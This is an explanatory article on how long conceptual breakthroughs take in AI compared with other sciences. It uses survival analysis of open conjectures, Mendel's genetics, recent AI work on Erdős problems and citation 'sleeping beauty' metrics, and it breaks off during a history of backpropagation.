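# How long conceptual breakthroughs take in AI research compared with other fields

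## What a conceptual breakthrough is and how its timing is measured

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea, method or theory that changes what later researchers build on, such as natural selection in biology. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, has also had conceptual breakthroughs. It is an open question whether they come more slowly or more unevenly in AI than in other sciences.

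Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how long conceptual breakthroughs take. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), some researchers expect that much more computing power, with perhaps moderate conceptual innovations, could bring AI systems to roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others think deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, trained on data by adjusting their connection strengths) lacks crucial components of intelligence, so significant conceptual breakthroughs must come first. If it does, the arrival of human-level AI depends largely on how long those breakthroughs take. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such breakthroughs rare, and hard to predict because there is so little data about them.

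A single number can't measure how long conceptual breakthroughs take, because "how long" can refer to several periods. A problem may stay open for decades before anyone has the idea that solves it. A published idea may go unread for some time. Researchers may accept an idea but lack the computers or data to make it work, and engineers may run a working machine for years before anyone can explain it. A field can move quickly through one of these periods and very slowly through another.

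### A short history of AI

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in summer 1956. In the proposal, John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal requested funding and did not define intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) recounts that early researchers instead picked particular abilities, such as reasoning or language use, and judged progress within their own research programmes.

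Much early AI work was symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols for a program to work through. The Logic Theorist, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved theorems of logic this way in 1956. People could trace what a symbolic program had done and why, but these programs failed outside carefully constrained settings. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells, date back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, but a network with a single adjustable layer could learn only simple distinctions. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again around the end of the 1980s. Between those collapses, backpropagation gave networks with several layers a practical way to learn.

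From the 1990s, statistical learning took over much of the field. Researchers fitted mathematically tractable models to data and used theory to estimate how well a model should do on new examples. Making the models bigger did not reliably help, because complex models tended to fit accidental patterns in their training data. Deep learning changed what researchers expected from bigger models. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network, and networks kept improving over the following years as researchers gave them more data and computation.

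The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, became the basis of large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Reasoning models, which followed in 2024, use extra computation to work through a problem at length before answering, and this improves their answers. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and, from January 2025, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As of late 2026, developers run such models as agents that plan and act over long tasks. The models can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet, as Nguyen notes, fail in very basic ways. He also argues that deep learning has much less explanatory theory behind it than symbolic AI or statistical learning had, even though it works far better than either.

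### What counts as a breakthrough

Some writers define a breakthrough very strictly. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) reserves the word for "an act of conceptual reframing", as when special relativity required physicists to abandon the framework of 1905 rather than rearrange its parts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws a similar line between exploratory creativity, which finds new things inside an existing conceptual space, and transformative creativity, which creates a new space. These definitions describe the largest breakthroughs well, but they are too strict for measuring rates, because most sciences have had too few breakthroughs of that size to support a good estimate. A looser test is whether later researchers build on an idea, and it admits methods as well as theories. In AI, the idea that a machine could discover useful internal features from data, without people specifying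 them, easily meets this test because almost everyone who works on deep learning builds on it.

An engineering gain makes an existing idea cheaper, faster or larger in scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. This did not require a new concept of what an image classifier is. The distinction between engineering gains and conceptual breakthroughs is still blurred, because some of the changes behind that factor of 44 may have been deep ideas, and the total does not separate them from routine improvements.

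A jump in a benchmark score is also different from a conceptual breakthrough. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. When OpenAI shared early results for o3, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that the model "achieves a breakthrough on a key abstract reasoning test", one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio was describing the model's score. The method behind it may also be a conceptual breakthrough, depending on what researchers later build with it.

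The measured time between conceptual breakthroughs can depend heavily on how they are defined. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) selects AI papers by criteria that include a clear method validated on a recognised benchmark, or a measurable improvement over earlier methods. These criteria suit a study of forecasting, which needs outcomes that someone can check, but as a definition of a conceptual breakthrough they would yield a great many every year, with almost no time between them. Such a definition would risk what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, which *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes as the assumption that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single line that ends in AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first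 monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

### Five dates and four waits

To time a breakthrough one needs five dates:

- someone states the problem;
- someone publishes the idea that solves it;
- researchers come to use the idea widely;
- a system based on the idea does what people hoped it would do;
- a theory explains why it works and predicts how it will behave.

The solution wait runs from the statement of a problem to the idea that solves it. The recognition lag runs from the idea's first publication to when researchers widely use it. The implementation lag runs from first publication to a working system. The theory lag runs from a working machine or method to the theory that explains it.

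These waits overlap, so adding them up overstates the total time. If someone publishes an idea in 1980, researchers adopt it widely in 1995, and a useful system arrives in 2000, the recognition lag is 15 years and the implementation lag is 20, but only 20 years have passed.

The dates also need not follow the order of the list. Alan Turing published his mathematical account of a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, so the theory lag for computers is negative. Nguyen gives spaceflight and semiconductors as other advances that grew out of existing theory. A working system can also come before recognition, and may cause that recognition.

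### Mendel's laws of heredity

Genetics shows how much the measured time to a breakthrough depends on the dates one picks. Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, Moravia, crossed pea plants and worked out that parents pass on traits in discrete units. Others in Brno had posed the problem before him, and Poczai, Bell and Hyvönen (2014), in *Imre Festetics and the Sheep Breeders' Society of Moravia*, trace it to the local wool trade. Sheep breeders met in 1836 to discuss inheritance in their stock. One of the speakers, Cyrill Napp, abbot of the monastery that Mendel later joined, went on to say that the real question was "what is inherited and how". Mendel read his paper to the city's natural history society in 1865 and published it in 1866.

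Several publications mentioned Mendel's paper over the next 34 years without grasping its main point, according to the biographical article *Johann Gregor Mendel*. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported the same results from their own experiments. Correns wrote that he thought he had found something new until he saw that Mendel had given the same explanation in the 1860s.

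Practical use followed within about ten years. *Agricultural science, plant breeding and the emergence of a Mendelian system* (Charnley, 2011) dates the release of the first Mendelian crop varieties in Britain to 1910. *History of the Plant Breeding Institute, Trumpington* (Brown) gives the same year for Little Joss, a wheat that Rowland Biffen had bred to have a Russian variety's resistance to yellow rust.

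The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genetic Timeline* lists the discoveries that gradually explained Mendel's laws. Walter Sutton observed in 1902 that chromosomes separate in the pattern Mendel's units require, and Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students showed in 1911 that chromosomes carry the genes. Oswald Avery's group identified DNA as the active substance in 1944, and James Watson and Francis Crick described its structure in 1953. Any of these could count as the theory that explains Mendel's laws.

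Even the date of publication is open to dispute. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* argues that the three botanists, not Mendel, formulated the laws of inheritance. If so, the timing should be measured from 1900.

| Wait | Years, if Mendel's paper of 1866 is the idea | Years, if the botanists' laws of 1900 are the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Solution wait, from 1836 | 30 | 64 |
| Recognition lag, to 1900 | 34 | 0 |
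| Implementation lag, to 1910 | 44 | 10 |
| Theory lag, to the chromosome theory of 1902 | 36 | 2 |
| Theory lag, to the structure of DNA in 1953 | 87 | 53 |

Scholars who agree on 1866 as the starting date still differ about when the neglect ended. *Seeds of doubt* puts the time from discovery to excitement at more than four decades, which implies that the reports of 1900 did not yet amount to real excitement. Estimates of how long genetics took can therefore differ, from a few decades to nearly a century, without any factual error. A comparison between AI and another field has to measure the time between the same two milestones in both.

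### Problems still open and ideas nobody remembers

Samples of breakthroughs usually leave out unsolved problems, which makes the average wait too short even when the dates are matched. For example, Mendel's 1866 paper covered seven pairs of traits in peas. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, reported that biologists had characterised the genes behind four of them more than a decade earlier, but had not found the other three. The average wait for the four known genes was therefore less than 146 years, while the other three had already been outstanding for 156. Counting those three as 156 years would still make the average too short, because they had yet to be found. Statisticians call such waiting times censored, meaning that they are known only to exceed the problem's present age. *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes* (2025) characterised the remaining three genes,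 159 years after Mendel's paper.

A survival curve gives the share of problems still unsolved at each age. It uses the unsolved cases without assuming whether or when they will be solved. If two of ten imaginary problems are solved within ten years, the curve stands at 80 per cent at age ten. Suppose that three of the remaining eight are only ten years old today, so they leave the count at that point. If one of the five older problems is solved in its second decade, four fifths of those five remain unsolved at age twenty. The curve at age twenty is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. In general, the curve is the product of the factors 1 − d/n for each interval, where n is the number of problems still under observation and d is the number solved.

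The hazard rate is the chance per year that something which has not yet happened will happen. If 40 problems are open in January and researchers solve two by December, the hazard rate for that year is 5 per cent. If the rate stays at 5 per cent, the share of problems still open after t years is 0.95 to the power t, or 60 per cent after ten years, 36 per cent after twenty and 8 per cent after fifty. The average wait is 20 years. On this assumption, a problem that has been open for fifty years is as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one.

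Real hazard rates are seldom constant, and a decline is easy to misread because it can happen even when the problems get no harder and the researchers no less able. If a field starts with 50 easy problems, each with a yearly hazard of 10 per cent, and 50 hard ones, each with a hazard of 1 per cent, the combined rate starts at 5.5 per cent. After 20 years, about 6 easy problems and 41 hard ones are left, so the combined rate has dropped to about 2.2 per cent. An old field has had longer to solve its easy problems than a young one, so a lower rate of solution in the old field may be little evidence of how well its researchers are doing.

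Hindsight selection is the bias of studying only ideas and problems that later became famous. Besides Mendel, Brno had another student of heredity, Imre Festetics, a Hungarian count who bred sheep. In 1819, before Mendel was born, Festetics published what he called "genetic laws of nature", including the rule that grandparents' traits can reappear in later generations. He did not find Mendel's ratios, and could hardly have done so, because the wool traits he studied depend on many genes. Still, Poczai and colleagues argue that he laid groundwork for genetics, and they report that his work then remained obscure for more than 170 years. A sample of discoveries taken from textbooks will include Mendel but not Festetics.

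A history of famous ideas can understate how long recognition takes, because it leaves out ideas that were never taken up. Suppose that a hundred sound ideas appear in the same year, and that researchers take up ten of them after five years, another ten after thirty, and the other eighty never. A historian of famous ideas will find only the twenty, with an average recognition lag of 17.5 years. Such a history can also overstate the lag, because long neglect makes a good story. If nine ideas are taken up after two years each and a tenth after 34, the average is 5.2 years, but people retell the story of the tenth. The best protection against both errors is a list of problems written down before anyone knew which of them would be solved.

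## From open problem to solution

The time from open problem to solution is easiest to measure in mathematics, because there is usually a record of when someone posed a conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved) and when someone settled it. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted both dates for each, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020) reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still unsolved closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This means that about half of the conjectures people remember as notable were still open 117 years after someone posed them.

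### How the half-life comes out of the data

AI Impacts drew its survival curve with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies in a new factor each time someone solves a problem instead of at fixed intervals. In an invented example with five conjectures, mathematicians solved A after 20 years, C after 60 and E after 150, while B is still open after 40 years and D after 90.

| Age in years | Event | Conjectures under observation | Factor | Share unsolved |
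|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Solution of A | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 40 | B leaves, still open | 4 | none | 80% |
| 60 | Solution of C | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 90 | D leaves, still open | 2 | none | 53% |
| 150 | Solution of E | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median wait for the three solved conjectures alone is 60 years. The survival curve, however, stays above one half until year 150, so its median is 150 years.

The curve ends at zero here only because the oldest conjecture happens to be solved. The same happened in the real data, where the last point, at 750 years, was zero. Bergal left that point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years would leave about 1 per cent of conjectures unsolved at that age, so the omitted point is consistent with it.

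On an exponential curve, the share of problems still open after t years is e^(−ht), where h is the yearly hazard rate. A half-life of 117 years gives h = ln 2 / 117, or about 0.6 per cent a year. After 50 years the share still open is e^(−0.0059 × 50), or 74 per cent, so the chance of a solution within 50 years is 26 per cent.

Bergal lists several biases that could push the half-life in different directions, but does not estimate their size. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, in which case the list is missing old unsolved conjectures and the half-life is too short. The list may also contain too many conjectures that were solved very recently. If mathematicians pose more conjectures now than they used to, the recently solved ones will tend to be young, which also makes the half-life too short. However, a conjecture may become notable because it is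 hard, so the half-life is probably too long for ordinary conjectures, most of which never get a Wikipedia page. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few cases, which could distort the fit in either direction.

### The frame problem and P versus NP

Bergal suggests that the conjecture data could help us guess how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. Two problems with well-documented dates show how close the resemblance is.

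John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged, in 1969. If a robot paints a block red, a person assumes that the block hasn't moved. A program that reasons only from stated rules cannot conclude this without a rule that painting a block doesn't move it. With 100 possible actions and 100 properties of the world, a programmer might need close to 10,000 rules, nearly all of them stating that some action has no effect on some property.

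The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that such a rule was harder to write than it looked. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. The logics of the time allowed the conclusion that the gun had become unloaded during the wait and the man had survived, because that story contained no more changes than the one in which the gun stayed loaded and the man died.

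Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991, building on earlier work by others. He wrote one rule for each property, under which the property holds after an action if the action brings it about, or if it held before and the action does not end it. This reduces the 10,000 rules to about 100, plus another 100 or so for when each action is possible. Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's title. It works only if the programmer can list everything that changes each property and the results of actions are certain. Indirect effects, such as a cup moving when someone moves the table under it, remained a difficulty, as did the endless list of things that can prevent an action from working. Philosophers had meanwhile borrowed the problem's name for the much wider question of how anyone with a great many beliefs knows which ones to reconsider when something happens. The restricted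 problem therefore took 22 years to solve, while the wider question is still open after 57.

P versus NP comes from computer science as a whole, but it matters to AI because many planning and search tasks are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP. The question, which Stephen Cook stated in 1971, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. After 55 years nobody has an accepted proof either way. That wait is not unusual, since 72 per cent of notable conjectures on the AI Impacts curve are still open at that age. The same curve gives a 12 per cent chance of a solution within 22 years, so Reiter's solution came early,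 but two cases are too few to confirm or refute a rate.

P versus NP is a conjecture with an exact statement and an agreed test of success, a correct proof. The frame problem became that definite only after people had narrowed it down. Many of AI's other problems, such as giving a machine common sense, have never become that definite. A language model will usually answer correctly that a block on a table stays there when it is painted, though nobody gave the model rules like Reiter's. One researcher could count that as a solution to the frame problem and another could say the model merely avoids it, so their solution dates would differ by decades.

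Partial success is also more useful in AI than in mathematics. A speech recogniser that gets a few words wrong is still useful, whereas a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Useful results should therefore come sooner in AI than proofs do in mathematics, even though an AI problem with no agreed test may never be officially solved. The figure of 117 years is a reasonable starting point only for AI problems that someone has stated as theorems.

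### New proofs and old ones

The AI Impacts list was last updated in 2020, so its half-life reflects how long human mathematicians took to solve problems. Since autumn 2025, AI systems have also been working on open problems, most visibly those of Paul Erdős. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left well over a thousand open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing on a website in 2023.

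The first big claim, made in October 2025, was wrong. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful work, but the solution waits had already ended when those papers came out.

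Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the same mistake recurred. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, who had been working with his friend Liam Price, announced an AI proof for problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running some 700 conjectures through the company's Gemini model. The team found new solutions to four problems and old, forgotten ones to nine.

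Even new proofs have to be counted carefully. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that these were nine formal statements from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Bloom also judges that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

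The solution to the unit distance problem, by contrast, can reasonably be called a conceptual breakthrough, if a fairly small one, because other researchers built on the idea so soon. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, 80 years later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove one version of another old Erdős conjecture.

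Some results fall between a new proof and the discovery of an existing one in the literature. OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The final step was apparently new in these two cases, but other people had already made much of the progress.

### A fixed list of problems

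Announcements like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because companies and hobbyists seldom publish their failures. A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published one on 1 September 2026. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 Erdős problems then open. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

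Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. One of these was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers, such as the powers of two, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could not be much smaller than 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

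By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures on the list had been solved, many in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A hazard rate of 0.6 per cent a year would imply about 0.1 solutions from 68 conjectures in three months. The gap is more striking because Bloom had picked hard problems. But Erdős worked mostly in areas that suit language models, such as combinatorics and number theory, so the list may overstate the change in mathematics generally. The problems are also not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, and one insight might settle several of those together.

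### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved many of Epoch's problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this is not a reliable success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and much of the work still lacks independent checking.

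OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs that Lean had not checked might contain serious errors.

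Even correct results may be weak evidence of how long open problems take to solve. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts and found seven notable. Several mathematicians also suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the questions. Including questions that a model posed and answered in the same week would make the average time to solution misleadingly short.

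On 26 October OpenAI announced a result much closer to P versus NP. The exponential time hypothesis holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, in less than exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI published an algorithm that it says is faster than that, and Anthropic also claims a disproof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP would stay open even if the proof is right. Lean has confirmed a slightly weaker version that would be enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that experts had not yet given a verdict on 7 November. If the disproof stands,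 the wait for a solution was about 27 years.

A Lean proof guarantees only the exact statement written in Lean. OpenAI's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came with such a proof in September. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026). A proved statement may also be weaker than the original problem. OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a third Millennium problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes.

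### Why the old half-life may no longer hold

A hazard rate depends on both the problem and the people working on it. Suppose a conjecture attracts two serious attempts a year, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of success. Its hazard rate is then about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems raise the number of attempts to 50 a year, each with the same independent chance, the rate rises to 14 per cent and the half-life falls from 117 years to less than five. Attention alone can have some of this effect. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before AI had made much difference, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine, though some of those changes recorded older proofs.

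Repeated attempts are far from independent, however. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its completed attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had had a 7 per cent chance, six successes out of six on one problem would have been almost impossible. The model could solve some of the problems but not most of them, and trying again with the same model did little to change that.

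A new kind of solver therefore produces a burst of solutions as it clears the problems within its reach, and the rate then falls, as in any mixture of easy and hard problems. The 17 solutions in three months are probably such a burst, so it would be a mistake to project that rate over years. Going back to 0.6 per cent would also be wrong, because each better model brings more problems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved none of the 68 in the run where Astra solved two.

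It is also hard to tell in advance which problems are easy. Problem 1 had been unsolved for 95 years, and one of Astra's two disproofs cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Such a solution does not necessarily introduce a new concept, even if the problem had been open for a long time.

All these problems came with a precise statement, which made rapid attempts and automatic checking possible. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Much of AI theory is still looking for the right questions, since nobody can write a Lean proof that a machine has common sense. Faster proof can shorten the wait for such a problem only after someone has stated it precisely enough for a proof to settle, as Reiter did for one version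 of the frame problem.

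## From first publication to recognition

A solution changes a field only once other researchers know about it and use it. Nobody records when that happens, so most studies of the recognition lag rely on citations. Anthony van Raan of Leiden University coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that is hardly cited for years and then suddenly cited often. Counts of sleeping beauties give a rough idea of how often recognition comes late. For backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, citations would give a badly wrong date of recognition.

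### How to find a sleeping beauty

Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, searched a database of about 40 million papers with a program that has four settings:

- the length of the sleep, in years from publication;
- the depth of the sleep, meaning the highest average number of citations a year that still counts as sleeping;
- the length of the waking period that follows;
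- the intensity of the waking, meaning the lowest average number of citations a year that counts as awake.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) gives the example of a paper that receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10, 15, 11 and 10 citations in its first twelve years. It averages 0.2 citations a year over the first five years and 8 a year over the next five. If a sleeping beauty must average at most 1 citation a year while asleep and at least 5 a year once awake, this paper qualifies with a five-year sleep. It doesn't qualify with a ten-year sleep, because it averages 4.1 citations a year over its first ten years.

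To avoid such arbitrary limits, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the real history falls below the line:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, m is the year with the most citations, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/m is the height of the line in year t. The paper above was cited most in year 9, with 15 citations, so the line rises by 15/9 citations a year.

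| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 5 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 9 | 11.67 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 10 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 15 | 15.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a B of about 24.6. Nearly all of this comes from the first six years, because the division shrinks the gap in any year when the paper already had several citations. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the citation history is furthest from the line, here year 5. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of zero.

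The highest score among 22 million papers was 11,600, for a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces. It awoke in 2002. Papers by famous authors can also be recognized late. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned quantum mechanics awoke only in 1994. The scores range from low to extreme with no natural gap, so the number of papers counted as sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff chosen.

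Recognition often came from outside the paper's own field. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 top-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. One of these papers, Karl Pearson's 1901 work on fitting lines and planes to points, introduced what is now a standard way to simplify large data sets. It began to be widely cited only in 2002, when far more people had such data sets. Late recognition may therefore reflect a new use for a paper rather than slowness among its first readers.

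### How many papers sleep and wake

In his main counts, van Raan included only papers that received at most one citation a year over ten years, then at least five a year over the next ten. His data ended in 2013, so the papers date from 1980 to 1994.

| Field | Papers that slept | Papers that then woke | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,035,533 | 389 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 1,168,181 | 265 | 2.3 |
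| Engineering and computer science | 1,155,532 | 367 | 3.2 |

These are rates among papers that slept, not all papers. The database holds very roughly 1.4 million physics papers from those years, so about 2.7 in every 10,000 slept for ten years and then woke.

The settings affect the rate more than the field does. With a five-year sleep, the physics rate triples to 11.8 per 10,000. With a ten-year sleep but at least ten citations a year afterwards, it falls to 0.4. Fields can have very similar rates when the settings match. For a five-year sleep and a five-year waking period, the rate is 11.5 per 10,000 in van Raan's physics counts and 12.2 in van Raan and Winnink's counts for medicine.

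None of these figures isolates AI. The engineering and computer science group is much wider. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016), it includes chemical engineering, and one of its sleeping beauties is about plant-derived food and female sex hormones. AI researchers also publish much of their work at conferences, which databases built around journals cover less well. Ke and colleagues warn that differences in citation habits make disciplines difficult to compare. The counts don't suggest that late recognition is unusually common in computing, but they don't rule that out for AI.

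A paper becomes much less likely to be recognized the longer it goes unnoticed. In medicine, doubling the time a paper goes unnoticed makes later recognition roughly ten times rarer. This may be because the most useful papers find readers first, so the ones still unnoticed are less useful, just as a field's easy problems get solved before its hard ones. The counts also miss the longest delays, because they leave out papers recognized after the data end.

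Obscurity does not explain most of the delays. Van Raan's 389 physics papers include 11 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 8 from the University of Cambridge. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) lists other causes that researchers have proposed, including too much to read, conflict with existing theory, too little promotion by the author, and multiple discovery, where several people independently find the same thing. Backpropagation involved several of these.

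### What backpropagation computes

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of a neural network's weights, or connection strengths, would affect the network's error. For example, a network with two weights might multiply an input x by a weight w₁ to get a hidden value h, then multiply h by a weight w₂ to get the output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, then h = 1 and y = 3. If the correct output is 5 and the error is defined as E = ½(y − 5)², then E = 2.

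The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, finding the slope of the error, meaning how fast E changes as each quantity rises:

1. For the output y, the slope is y − 5 = −2, so raising the output would lower the error.
2. For the weight w₂, it is −2 × h = −2.
3. For the hidden value h, it is −2 × w₂ = −6.
4. For the weight w₁, it is −6 × x = −12.

A training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step of 0.01 times the slope, w₂ rises to 3.02 and w₁ to 0.62. The output becomes 3.74 and the error drops from 2 to 0.79.

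The method is efficient because it calculates each slope from the one after it. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that this backward calculation finds every slope with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run of the network, however many weights there are. Nudging one weight at a time and running the network again would take a million extra runs for a million weights.

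Useful networks also pass each hidden value through a curve, and the calculation includes the slope of that curve. Early researchers faced a serious obstacle because their artificial neurons switched abruptly from off to on. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so no information about the error gets back to the earlier weights.

### Who discovered it

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long computation, not neural networks, and he wrote the thesis in Finnish. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976 and did not promote them as an efficient way to calculate slopes. They attracted little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

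Other people kept finding the same method. Griewank credits Gerardi Ostrowski with using it in chemical engineering about five years before Linnainmaa. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose slopes could not be computed efficiently. Control theorists used a closely related method in the 1950s. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of such methods, also describes how independent researchers repeatedly invented backpropagation.

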